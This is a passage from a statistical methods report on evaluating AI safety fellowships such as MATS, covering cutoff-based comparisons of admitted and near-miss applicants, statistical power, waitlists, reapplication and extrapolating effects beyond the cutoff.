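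The first stage would be smaller near the cutoff, because the person at the top of a waitlist is the first to get a place when someone declines. If 30 streams each had a waitlist and the 12 extra places went to 12 of the people at the top, 40% of the applicants closest to an offer would have joined the programme. The first stage near the cutoff would then be 46 percentage points. A fuzzy design can work with that, as long as MATS kept both the original decisions and the final list of fellows.

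The bigger difficulty is that the cutoff is spread across many short lists, one for each stream. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers the 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The longest list had 24 names and the typical one had seven. Across all streams, two ranked applicants received offers for every one waitlisted, so a stream with seven names would make four or five offers. Its narrow winner and near-miss applicant might be the fifth and sixth people on the list.

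Two neighbours on a MATS mentor's ranked list may not be close in ability. Unlike an NIH reviewer, the mentor probably knows where the cutoff will fall, because she knows how many fellows she can supervise. She therefore has the most reason to think hard about the last person she accepts and the first she rejects. If her judgement is good, the person she accepts will have better prospects. The lists also contain only rankings, so they don't show the size of the gap between two applicants.

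The composite score also cannot stand in for the mentors' rankings. The 25 correlations between the composite and a stream's ranking ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. Because the lists are so short, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.41 even if the true correlation were the same small number in every stream. The results are therefore compatible with every stream giving the same slight weight to whatever the composite measures, although the analyst took the range as a sign that streams vary substantially in how closely they follow the composite.

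*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* provides better evidence that mentors want different things. Streams working on interpretability, which studies what happens inside an AI model, strongly favoured applicants with high grades for mathematics and research. Streams working on controlling and overseeing AI systems leaned towards software engineering and soft skills. An applicant who ranks sixth on one list might well rank second on another.

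MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that streams rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to send each successful person a single offer. This complicates the idea of a near miss, because each stream has its own cutoff, set by the lowest-ranked person who gets a place there. An applicant misses out only if she falls below the cutoff of every stream that ranked her. If she came sixth in a stream that took five and ninth in one that took four, she missed by one place in the first and five in the second, and it is natural to treat her as one place short.

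But an applicant who was on only one stream's list, in sixth place, is also one place short, and her prospects may be worse. Applicants with higher composites tended to be on more mentors' lists (the correlation was 0.25). Being on several lists also gives an applicant more chances of an offer, so those who got offers are more likely to have been on several. An analyst should therefore compare people who were on the same number of lists, which divides an already small group further. The matching also did not follow a strict rule for everyone. Of the 108 people who accepted, 18 went to a stream they had not listed as a preference, often because they had not submitted any preferences.

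Combining cohorts would help, but MATS has changed its selection process. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, streams reviewed their own applicants in cohorts 7 and 8, cohort 9 added a partial central review, and cohort 10 (summer 2026) had the full central process. Only cohort 10 has the composite gate. Mentors chose fellows in all four cohorts, so the cutoff between offers and the waitlist is better suited to pooling, if MATS kept the mentors' lists.

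### How well did applications predict performance?

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well application data predicted the average of those ratings in the three cohorts before summer 2026. It reports R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application data account for.

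| Cohort | Fellows in the regression | R² | R² that unrelated data would give on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The commentary puts the share below 25% in every cohort, but two of the three values are higher. The last column is needed because a regression with many predictors and few people finds patterns in noise. It assumes five predictors in cohort 7 and nine in the others, which appear to be the numbers in the analyst's list of application data. Judged by that column, the data predicted nothing in cohort 7 and a modest amount in the other two.

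These figures cover only admitted fellows. MATS had already removed the applicants it thought weakest, which makes prediction harder, and the mentors had chosen the people they were rating. The figures therefore do not show that MATS's selection is close to random.

Data on fellows alone can be misleading, as the coding test shows. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that test scores predicted admission, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78, but were nearly unrelated to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts. The analyst called this a paradox and recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

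Selection can produce the same pattern even if coding skill matters. Suppose 100 applicants divide evenly into four groups, according to whether they code well and whether they have a strong research record. Coding well adds 1 point to a mentor's rating and a strong record adds 2, so good coders would average 1 point more than the others if every applicant were rated. The programme admits everyone with at least one of the two strengths. Half of the good coders it admits also have a strong record and score 3 points, and the other half score 1, so they average 2. The other fellows all have a strong record, so they also average 2. Among fellows, coding skill therefore appears to make no difference. The same collider bias affects comparisons of researchers who carry on after a rejection, and a test that helps to decide admission is always vulnerable to it.

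Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would be easier if selection scores only weakly predicted performance in that range. An evaluator can't confirm this from mentors' ratings, because nobody rated the people MATS turned away. For the same reason, an evaluator can't use those ratings as the outcome in the comparison.

Publications are more promising. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a record of alumni's papers, and anyone could search for rejected applicants' papers in the same way. Application data predicted whether alumni had published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but the true accuracy is probably lower because the analyst tested each model on the same 21 to 87 people used to fit it.

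An evaluator also has to wait for publications to appear. Among people whose latest cohort was the ninth, 14% had published after about six months, compared with 62% of those from cohort 6.0 after about two years.

### Rejected applicants who come back

Many of the people MATS turns away apply again. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the 2,200 summer applicants who answered a question about past applications (about 26%) said they had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants therefore made up 86 of the 188 ranked people in this comparison (46%), and most of them had presumably been turned down before.

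Among empirical applicants who reached mentor review, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of new ones, a difference much larger than chance would be likely to produce. The analyst nevertheless attributed the gap between the two groups mainly to the early stages and thought that mentors did not see them very differently. Returning applicants may have improved since they first applied, or those who came close the first time may be the most likely to reapply. The application form asked only whether people had applied before, so the answers can't distinguish these explanations. MATS may be able to, because the analysis uses an anonymous identifier for each person and application records from five cohorts.

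Reapplication contaminates the comparison group because some near-miss applicants later receive the fellowship. MATS encourages reapplication and says that it routinely admits people who have applied "numerous times". For summer 2026, it planned to announce decisions between mid-March and early April. MATS (2026) then opened an autumn cohort, which took applications until 7 June and runs from 28 September to 4 December. Someone who narrowly missed the summer programme could have started the autumn one less than four months after the summer fellows began. The winter cohort follows in January 2027.

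With three cohorts a year, near-miss applicants can reapply at least three times before an evaluator measures outcomes at 18 months. Returning applicants had about a 10% chance of an offer in summer 2026, assuming two thirds of those ranked got one. At those odds, three attempts would give an applicant a 27% chance of getting in, and near-miss applicants probably have better odds. Nearly half of the unsuccessful R01 applications at NIH eventually succeeded on a later attempt.

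### Rejected applicants who go elsewhere

Near-miss applicants can also join another AI safety programme. MATS advises people who want to improve their chances to take part in research programmes such as SPAR and PIBBSS, or a technical boot camp such as ARENA. Rejected applicants who follow this advice get some of the training and contacts that MATS would have provided.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay's dataset of fellowship alumni, has the best figures on movement between programmes. Of the alumni, 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one he was tracking, and 11.1% did one afterwards. Among the 218 MATS alumni, 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one after, while for ERA the figures were 9.5% before and 20.2% after. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

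These numbers cover only people who got into at least one of the nine fellowships. They don't include the share of rejected applicants who found a place elsewhere, which is needed to judge substitution. That share could be higher than 11%, since someone MATS has just turned down needs another programme more than someone who has just finished one does. It could also be lower, because similar programmes would reject many of the same applicants.

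Some applicants move between selection routes within MATS. Neel Nanda, who mentors on interpretability, chooses fellows separately, through an online trial. MATS (2025) planned five weeks of training for about 32 people, of whom about eight would go on to the 12-week summer programme. The others would be a flawed near-miss comparison group because they would also have had the five weeks of training. On MATS's summer page, another mentor offers to interview people from the trial whom Nanda does not take. The analysis found 23 of Nanda's trainees in the main selection process. Streams ranked 13 of them, including eight whom the composite gate would have stopped.

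### Admitting everyone above a fixed bar

MATS has a limited number of places, so its cutoff depends on who else applies. A programme could instead set an absolute bar, say 7 out of 10, and admit everyone who reaches it. The cutoff would then mean the same thing in every round, which makes cohorts easier to combine, and no near-miss applicants would later be admitted from a waitlist. But reviewers who know the bar can nudge a favoured applicant over it. Start-Up Chile's school avoided this problem because its judges did not know the cutoff.

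At MATS, the closest match to a choice between admitted and near-miss applicants is the decision on who stays for the 6 to 12 months after the main programme. Fellows apply with a research project and need their mentor's endorsement, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted about 80% of those who applied. About 75% of all fellows continue, so roughly 94% must apply, and in a cohort of 120 about 22 people would apply and be turned down. Comparing fellows just above and below the cutoff would measure the effect of the extension on people who had already been fellows. It would also require a numerical score, whereas MATS describes the decision as based on mentors' endorsement and a double-blind review of fellows' work during the programme. If the reviewers give marks, those could serve as the score, but cases where a mentor withholds endorsement would have to be treated as exceptions to it.

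## How small an effect could one fellowship detect?

Comparing narrow winners with near-miss applicants may reveal little about a fellowship's effect, even with a clear cutoff, complete scores and a record of every applicant's later career. With a few dozen people on each side of the cutoff, luck in the job market can produce a large gap between the groups or hide one. Before looking up any careers, an evaluator can calculate how large the effect would have to be for the study to detect it.

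### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect when the true effect has a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study can detect with a chosen level of power, conventionally 80%.

Suppose that n₁ applicants got an offer and n₀ did not, and that the outcome is whether a person works in AI safety 18 months after the decision. Let p be the share who would do so without the fellowship, known as the base rate. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average over n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Adding the variances of the two groups and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap between them:

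SE = √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

A test at the 5% level counts an estimate as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If researchers could repeat the study many times, their estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% of the estimates to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

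minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SE

In its summer 2026 round, MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on the waitlist. If 50% of applicants would work in the field without the fellowship, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(0.25 × (1/126 + 1/63)) = 0.077. The minimum detectable effect is then about 22 percentage points, which means the fellowship would have to raise the share working in the field from 50% to 72% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This calculation assumes that MATS chose among the 189 people by lottery.

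Effects are hardest to detect at a base rate of 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there. At a base rate of 20%, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 17 points, but an effect that large would nearly double the number of people in the field. The formula slightly overstates the minimum detectable effect when effects are large, because outcomes vary less when nearly everyone succeeds.

The waitlist is half the size of the offer group and accounts for two thirds of the variance of the estimate. Adding 63 equally good rejected applicants would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 18 points. Even an unlimited number would lower it only to 12 or 13 points, because only 126 people have offers.

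### Why a cutoff comparison needs more people

MATS did not hold a lottery. A regression at the cutoff has to separate the effect of an offer from the effect of having a higher score, and the two go closely together because the score decides who gets the offer. In the regression

Y = a + τT + bX + error

T is 1 for applicants above the cutoff and X is the selection score. Only the variation in T that the score does not predict helps to estimate τ. If ρ is the correlation between T and X, the score predicts a share ρ² of the variation in T and leaves 1 − ρ². In a lottery ρ is zero, so the cutoff design needs more people by a factor of

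1 / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the cutoff is at the mean. Applicants above the cutoff score 0.80 on average and those below it −0.80, a gap of 1.60. The standard deviation of T is 0.5, because half the applicants are on each side. The correlation between T and X is the gap times the standard deviation of T, divided by the standard deviation of X, or 1.60 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.80. Squaring the unrounded correlation gives 2/π, or 0.637, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.637) = 2.75. The economist Arthur Goldberger derived this result in 1972.

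The standard error grows with the square root of the factor, √2.75 = 1.66. A fellowship the size of MATS that scored all 189 people on one scale could therefore detect an effect of about 36 points, though MATS has no common score at this cutoff. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, calculated the factor for other cases. If two thirds of applicants are on one side of the cutoff, as with MATS's offers and waitlist, the factor is 2.46, which lowers the detectable effect only to 34 points. If scores are spread evenly, the factor is 4.

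These factors assume that outcomes rise in a straight line with the score, that the award has the same effect on everyone and that the analyst uses every applicant. Schochet expected them to be a lower bound. In practice, analysts keep only the applicants within a bandwidth of the cutoff, which leaves fewer people. Within a narrow band, even bell-shaped scores are spread almost evenly, so the factor for the remaining applicants is close to 4. Fitting a quadratic curve on each side, as bias correction often requires, raises the factor for evenly spread scores from 4 to 9.

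Using data from four published education studies, Deke and Dragoset (2012) found in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that a cutoff study needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial of the same precision, mainly because of the bandwidth. Even at a factor of 9, the fellowship above could detect only effects of about 65 points or more. If half the applicants would enter the field anyway, the fellowship could raise that share by at most 50 points.

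Treating applicants in a narrow band around the cutoff as if a lottery had chosen among them avoids fitting a line, but it uses fewer people. With 30 applicants on each side, the minimum detectable effect is again about 36 points.

A programme can make a more exact calculation from its own scores. *Power calculations for regression-discontinuity designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare, 2019) introduced software that estimates power for bias-corrected methods and lets analysts try other bandwidths and sample sizes. A later package, *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026), also calculates the minimum detectable effect.

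Adjusting for earlier publications or work experience can recover some precision. If these explained a fifth of the variation in outcomes beyond what the score predicts, the smallest detectable effect would fall from 36 points to 32. But adjustment also gives analysts more choices, and so more opportunities to find a result that is significant by chance.

### How many people would a 10-point effect take?

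An effect of 10 percentage points could easily be worth paying for. If a place cost $50,000, the fellowship would add one person to the field for every ten places, at $500,000 each. Rearranging the formula for two groups of equal size gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8 / effect)² = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8 / 0.10)² = 392

To detect a 10-point effect, a cutoff study with bell-shaped scores needs about 1,080 applicants in each group, 2.75 times the roughly 390 a randomized trial needs. Detecting a 5-point effect would take four times as many applicants in either design.

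A fuzzy design needs even more people. With a first stage of 67 points, the rough average for MATS's waitlist, a 10-point effect produces a jump in outcomes of only 6.7 points, so the required sample is about 2.2 times as large (1/0.67²). The table also includes a first stage of 46 points, the rough figure for the applicants closest to an offer.

| Study able to detect a 10-point effect | People needed in each group |
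|---|---|
| Lottery | 390 |
| Cutoff, everyone follows it | 1,080 |
| Cutoff, first stage of 67 points | 2,400 |
| Cutoff, first stage of 67 points, outcomes known for 80% | 3,000 |
| Cutoff, first stage of 46 points | 5,100 |
| Cutoff, first stage of 46 points, outcomes known for 80% | 6,400 |

For a single round of 189 people, a first stage of 67 points raises the minimum detectable effect from 36 points to about 53, which is more than the maximum of 50 points that a fellowship could add to a 50% base rate. The formula overstates the minimum for large effects, so the study might still detect a fellowship that put almost every fellow into the field, but not one with a much smaller effect.

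The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations*, a blog post by the economist David McKenzie, describes a similar problem with business grants. In his example, a randomised trial needs 132 firms in each group to detect a 20% rise in profits, while a cutoff study with evenly spread scores needs 526. The cutoff study needs 3,284 if crossing the cutoff raises the chance of a grant by 60 percentage points and the analyst also drops firms far from the cutoff.

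Missing outcomes reduce precision somewhat, but the bias they introduce is a bigger problem. Suppose an evaluator finds nearly every fellow but only three quarters of the waitlisted applicants. If 60% of the waitlisted applicants she finds are in the field, but only 20% of those she can't find are, the true share for the waitlist is 50%. She would record 60% and underestimate the fellowship's effect by 10 points. A larger sample with the same follow-up rates would not reduce this error.

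### Two ways to misread a small study

With a minimum detectable effect of 36 points, the standard error is 36/2.8, or about 13 points. If the fellowship actually raises the share in the field by 10 points, the study would find a significant effect only about 12% of the time. The other 88% of the time, a careless reader would conclude that the fellowship did not work.

A non-significant estimate of 5 points would have a 95% interval from about −20 to 30. That range includes a fellowship that drives people out of the field and one twice as effective as the invented Programme A. Reporting only "no significant effect" would hide this uncertainty.

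Calculating a study's power from the effect it observed, as some researchers do after a null result, gives no information beyond the p-value. An estimate that only just reaches significance always gives a power of about 50%, whatever the true effect. The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends reporting the minimum detectable effect instead for completed studies.

Small studies that find a significant effect usually overestimate it. Here an estimate must be at least 25 points to be significant, so if the true effect is 10 points, every significant positive estimate is at least two and a half times the true effect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it starts to become a problem below 50%. For this fellowship it would be about 3, and the average significant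 estimate would be about 31 points.

Large samples don't prevent exaggeration if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex ratio at birth seldom exceed 1 or 2 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

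Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff estimate for the NIH's F32 fellowship was 0.86 extra papers, with a standard error of 0.41, so an estimate had to be at least 0.80 to be significant. If the true gain were 0.5 papers, the significant estimates from studies like theirs would average about 1.0. So if they or a journal would have given less attention to a null result, their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

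Selective publication makes low power a problem for a whole field. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2021) examined 45 cutoff studies from three leading political science journals. Among the studies whose main result fell within 20% of the significance threshold, 14 had a significant result and five did not (p = 0.03). The researchers obtained data for 36 of the 45 studies and calculated the power of 64 analyses. Only 22% had 80% power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and only 56% had that much power to detect an effect of 0.5. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% base rate, 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points.

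Stommes and colleagues found a larger excess of significant results among studies that chose bandwidths by automatic rules, which counts against their suspicion that analysts were picking convenient ones. When they reanalysed the data with one modern method, the estimates changed little and the standard errors grew. They concluded that low power combined with selective publication was a likely cause of the excess, though they could not rule out every other kind of selective analysis.

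If 20 fellowships each had a true effect of 10 points and ran the small study described here, two or three would find a significant effect. If only those published their results, funders would see effects of about 30 points and conclude that fellowships are three times as effective as they are.

### What a small study can still say

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The analyst first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 10 points in either direction. At the 5% level, a study passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and 10. An interval from the study above extends 21 points on each side of the estimate, so it could not fit in that range whatever the estimate. A cutoff study needs about 1,180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing this test when the true effect is zero, slightly more than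 it needs to detect a 10-point effect.

The small study can still rule out very large effects. An estimate of exactly zero, for example, would be hard to reconcile with a true effect above 21 points. That would be evidence against a programme's claim that most of its successful alumni owed their careers to it.

A Bayesian analysis combines the study with what people had reason to believe beforehand. The analyst expresses that belief as a bell curve, called the prior, with a mean m and a standard deviation s. The updated best estimate is

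m + w × (study's estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + SE²)

A noisy study has a small w, so it changes the evaluator's estimate only a little. Studies of NIH's training awards suggested gains of roughly 4 to 7 points in the chance of winning a later grant. Suppose an evaluator therefore starts with a prior mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 10. If the new study's standard error is 12.8 points, w is 0.38.

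| | Before the study | After an estimate of 30 points | After an estimate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the effect | 5 points | 14 points | 3 points |
| Chance that the effect is positive | 69% | 97% | 65% |
| Chance that it exceeds 10 points | 31% | 71% | 19% |

An estimate of 30 points is statistically significant, but this analysis halves it because an effect that large was unlikely from the start. Halving it corrects for some of the exaggeration. An estimate of zero is a null result in the ordinary analysis, but here it lowers the chance of an effect above 10 points from 31% to 19%. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant can use those probabilities without a significance test.

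The method's weakness is that the prior has a lot of influence when the study is small. An evaluator whose prior had a standard deviation of 20 points would revise the same estimate of 30 to 23. Reporting results for both sceptical and optimistic priors shows readers how much comes from the data. Gelman and Carlin similarly warn that the effect assumed in a power calculation should come from evidence outside the study, since small preliminary studies tend to exaggerate effects.

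### How many cohorts would it take?

Combining k similar cohorts divides the minimum detectable effect by √k. If the minimum is 36 points with one cohort, detecting an effect of 10 points takes (36/10)², or about 13 cohorts. The table gives the approximate number of cohorts needed, each with 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist, again assuming bell-shaped scores and a regression that uses everyone.

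| True effect | Everyone follows the cutoff | First stage of 67 points | First stage of 46 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 15 points | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| 10 points | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| 5 points | 51 | 114 | 243 |

MATS plans to run three cohorts a year. At that rate, 13 cohorts would take more than four years, 29 nearly ten, and 61 about twenty. An evaluator would then have to wait another 18 months for the last cohort's outcomes. By that time the fellowship and the job market will have changed so much that the average across cohorts may not apply to the current programme.

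Smaller programmes generally need to pool their data. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time. Even if it used a lottery to choose between 15 fellows and 15 near-miss applicants, it could not reliably detect an effect below about 50 points. Suppose 17 programmes, the number the 2026 audit covered, each supplied 30 fellows and 30 near-miss applicants. One pooled round could detect an effect of about 15 points if everyone followed the cutoff, or about 22 points with a first stage of 67 points.

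These figures assume that each applicant appears once. If someone applied to two programmes and appears twice, the data contain less information than they would with the same number of different applicants, so the standard errors must account for the repeats. Substitution between fellowships also makes the average effect hard to interpret, since 5 points could mean that fellowships do little or that each is a good replacement for the others.

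The pooled average can also hide differences between programmes. An average effect of 10 points could come from every programme adding 10, or from a third of them adding 30 and the rest nothing. A funder would want to expand all the programmes in the first case but close most of them in the second. Telling these cases apart takes far more data than estimating the average. If an analyst splits the pooled sample in half, the standard error of the difference between the effects in the two halves is twice that of the overall effect. Finding a 10-point difference between the halves therefore takes four times as many people as finding an average effect of 10 points.

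The replication of the Matthew effect pooled 1,699 early-career applicants near the threshold from six funders, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points if the two groups were equal in size. But the small pooled difference combined a large advantage for winners at one funder with a disadvantage at another.

Small biases also matter more as the sample grows. The title of *Asymdystopia* (2017), a paper on education studies, refers to the growing risk of false conclusions when researchers design studies to detect ever smaller effects. Suppose fellowships have no effect, but a bias adds a spurious 3 points because fellows are easier to trace or staff choose slightly better people at the margin. The chance of wrongly finding a significant effect would be about 6% in the single-cohort study, compared with 5% without bias. It would be 13% in a pooled study large enough to detect a true effect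 of 10 points, and 39% in one large enough to detect 5 points.

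## What does an effect at the cutoff leave out?

Even a pooled study with thousands of applicants would estimate a fellowship's effect only on people near the cutoff. This marginal effect can differ a good deal from the average effect on all fellows. A funder mainly needs the marginal effect to choose between 60 and 70 places, but needs the average effect to decide whether the programme should exist.

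Suppose a programme with 60 fellows has fixed costs of $3 million and spends a further $50,000 on each place, for a total of $6 million. A cutoff study finds that it raises marginal fellows' chance of entering the field by 10 percentage points. Ten more places would cost $500,000 and add about one person to the field. The study does not measure the average effect on all 60 fellows, which could be larger or smaller. If that average is 20 points, the whole programme adds 12 people at $500,000 each, but if it is 5 points, the programme adds three people at $2 million each.

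### The dispute over exceptional fellows

The 2026 audit of AI safety programmes recommended cutoff comparisons, but someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that these would understate a programme's value. They argued that the 15th and 16th candidates for a cohort of 15 barely differ, while the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to have entered the field without help, so the fellowship may do the most for applicants near the cutoff.

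An invented cohort of 15 fellows shows that either side could be right. The three strongest fellows produce 150 units of useful research in total, and the other twelve produce 120.

| | Each of the top three | Each of the other twelve | Average effect on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the fellowship | 50 | 10 | |
| Output without it, if the top three would have done as well anyway | 50 | 7 | 2.4 |
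| Output without it, if the fellowship greatly helped the top three | 30 | 7 | 6.4 |

A cutoff study would find an effect of 3 units whether the top three fellows gained nothing or 20 units each. That is slightly above the average effect in the first case and less than half of it in the second. Because there are only three of them, leaving them out can inflate the estimate by at most a quarter, unless the fellowship harms them, but the estimate can fall short of the average by any amount. The overstatement is larger if many fellows would have succeeded anyway. If the effect fell steadily from 3 units at the cutoff to zero for the best fellow, the average would be only 1.5.

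Part of the dispute depends on which outcome is measured. The auditor is probably right about entry to the field, because a fellowship can do little to raise the chances of applicants who would almost certainly enter anyway. The objection is stronger for outcomes without a ceiling, such as the quality of someone's research or the organisations they found.

For those outcomes, an evaluator would need to know how equally strong people fare without the fellowship. The ERC study found weak evidence that top-ranked winners gained the most. Applicants who decline an offer may be a poor comparison group, because many of them probably decline for something better.

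It also matters whether selectors can identify exceptional fellows in advance. If they cannot, some of those people score near the cutoff and the study includes them. Angrist and Rokkanen (2015) explain in *Wanna Get Away?* that other economists have described a cutoff estimate as an average over all types of applicant, weighted by each type's chance of scoring at the cutoff.

Suppose a fellowship admits the top tenth of its applicants by score, and that true quality and noise both follow a bell curve. If the scores have a reliability of 0.3, about 13% of people at the cutoff are among the best 5% of applicants by true quality, compared with about 21% of everyone admitted. If the reliability is 0.8, the share at the cutoff is still 13%, but the share among everyone admitted is just over 40%. Fellows at the cutoff are therefore more representative of the cohort when scores are noisier, but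 the very best applicants are still under-represented among them.

The evidence on how well AI safety programmes spot exceptional people is anecdotal and mixed. The ML4Good commenter could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of admitted participants who ended up in the top tenth. But the senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues had at first considered one of the two most promising to be "below average".

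### Estimating effects away from the cutoff

Estimating the effect on the strongest fellows is hard because no one with their scores was rejected. The simplest approach extends the line fitted to rejected applicants past the cutoff and uses it to estimate how fellows would have done without the award.

Angrist and Rokkanen tried this with Boston's three exam schools, which are public schools that admit students on test scores and grades. They asked whether high-scoring students at the most selective school, Boston Latin School, would have done worse at the next school down, and whether rejected applicants to the least selective, the O'Bryant School, would have gained from a place. The answers depended heavily on the type of curve they fitted. Switching from a quadratic to a cubic curve changed the sign of the estimated effect on maths scores for students 15 percentiles above the Latin School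 cutoff. Using only the slopes near the cutoff did not solve the problem and made the estimates less precise.

They then used the fact that the selection score alone decides who gets an offer. The score is therefore the only source of selection bias. If other information about applicants accounts for the whole relation between score and outcome, the analyst can ignore the score and compare admitted and rejected applicants who are alike in other ways. With x for that information and r for the score, the assumption is

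E(Y₀ | r, x) = E(Y₀ | x) and E(Y₁ | r, x) = E(Y₁ | x)

This is a much stronger assumption than smoothness at the cutoff, but the analyst can partly test it by looking at rejected and admitted applicants separately. If the score still predicts outcomes in either group after the analyst controls for x, the assumption is false. Angrist and Rokkanen also used a weaker version, which has to hold only within a certain distance of the cutoff.

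For students who applied in 9th grade, they controlled for earlier state test scores, family income, race, sex and a few other characteristics. Within 10 percentiles of the cutoffs, the selection score then no longer predicted later results. Within 20 percentiles, it still did in three of the statistical tests, two of them only marginally. An offer from O'Bryant raised English scores by 0.17 standard deviations at the cutoff, and would have raised the scores of rejected applicants further below it by an estimated 0.18 to 0.20. Latin School had no clear effect on its students, whether they were near the cutoff or well above it. In this case the effect at the cutoff was a good guide to the effects elsewhere.

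The method failed for students who applied in 7th grade, whose most recent earlier test scores were from 4th grade. It also had trouble with the strongest applicants. Nobody without a Latin School offer had characteristics that implied more than about an 85% chance of getting one, so applicants with a higher chance than that had no comparison group. A fellowship estimating its effect on its top three fellows would have the same problem.

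### Could application data support these methods?

Controlling for the inputs to the score does not help. MATS's composite score is a fixed formula, so two empirical applicants with the same inputs have the same composite, and both pass the gate or both fail it unless one gets in by another route. The analyst needs separate evidence of ability, such as earlier papers or a coding test that does not enter the score. For the roughly one in four applicants who had applied before, scores from an earlier round might serve the same purpose as Boston's earlier tests.

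Mentors' rankings are harder to replace with other data, because mentors draw on interviews and work tests. The analyst can check whether a mentor's ranking still predicts careers after controlling for the CV, but a small programme would learn little from this. With 63 people on the waitlist, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation only if it is about 0.35 or more, so a correlation of 0.2 would usually go unnoticed. If half the applicants enter the field, a correlation of 0.2 means that each standard deviation of the mentor's score goes with a 10-point higher chance of entry. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants who scored two standard deviations lower would then give a bias of 20 points.

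Boston's school admissions, like MATS, match applicants' preferences with rankings. For each school, Angrist and Rokkanen kept only the applicants whose offer there depended on clearing its cutoff, meaning those who had listed it first or had not qualified for any school they preferred to it. An evaluator could do the same for each MATS stream if MATS had followed its matching rule, but some fellows went to streams they had not listed.

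Programmes with several reviewers could try the method in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* (Rokkanen, 2015). It treats several measures of an applicant as noisy readings of one underlying ability, and assumes that the readings don't help predict later success once that ability is known. The assumption fails if one reviewer sees promise that the others miss.

A programme whose cutoff has moved can also estimate effects away from the cutoff, by comparing applicants with the same score whom one cutoff would admit and another would reject. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a Colombian student loan scheme. Suppose a fellowship admitted everyone above 64 in one year and everyone above 70 in the next, using comparable scores. Below 64, where nobody got in,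 the first year's applicants were 5 percentage points more likely to enter the field than second-year applicants with the same score. At a score of 67, 62% of the first year's applicants (all fellows) entered the field, compared with 45% of the second year's (all rejected). If the 5-point difference between years would also have held at 67, the first group's rate without the fellowship would have been 50%, so the effect is 12 percentage points. This method works only for scores between the two cutoffs, so it gives no estimate for the top fellows.

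When no such assumption is credible, an analyst can report a range. In the invented Programme A, 50% of applicants at the cutoff of 70 would enter the field without the fellowship, and 90% of fellows who scored 95 do enter it. If applicants with higher scores are at least as likely to enter without the fellowship, between 50% and 100% of those fellows would have entered anyway, so the effect lies between −10 and +40 percentage points. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) derives ranges from similar assumptions. *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) instead limits how much the unseen outcome can vary. If the chance of entry without the fellowship rises by at most 1.5 percentage points for each point of the score, at most 87.5% would have entered anyway, and the lower end of the range becomes +2.5. The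 true effect in the example is 15 percentage points, and the range is too wide to show whether strong fellows gain more or less than marginal ones.

### Jobs that someone else would have filled

The discussion so far covers only the fellowship's effect on applicants. The field gains a person only if the fellow would not have entered it without the fellowship and the job would not have gone to someone equally good. If someone equally good would have taken the job, the fellowship has only changed who holds it, which economists call displacement.

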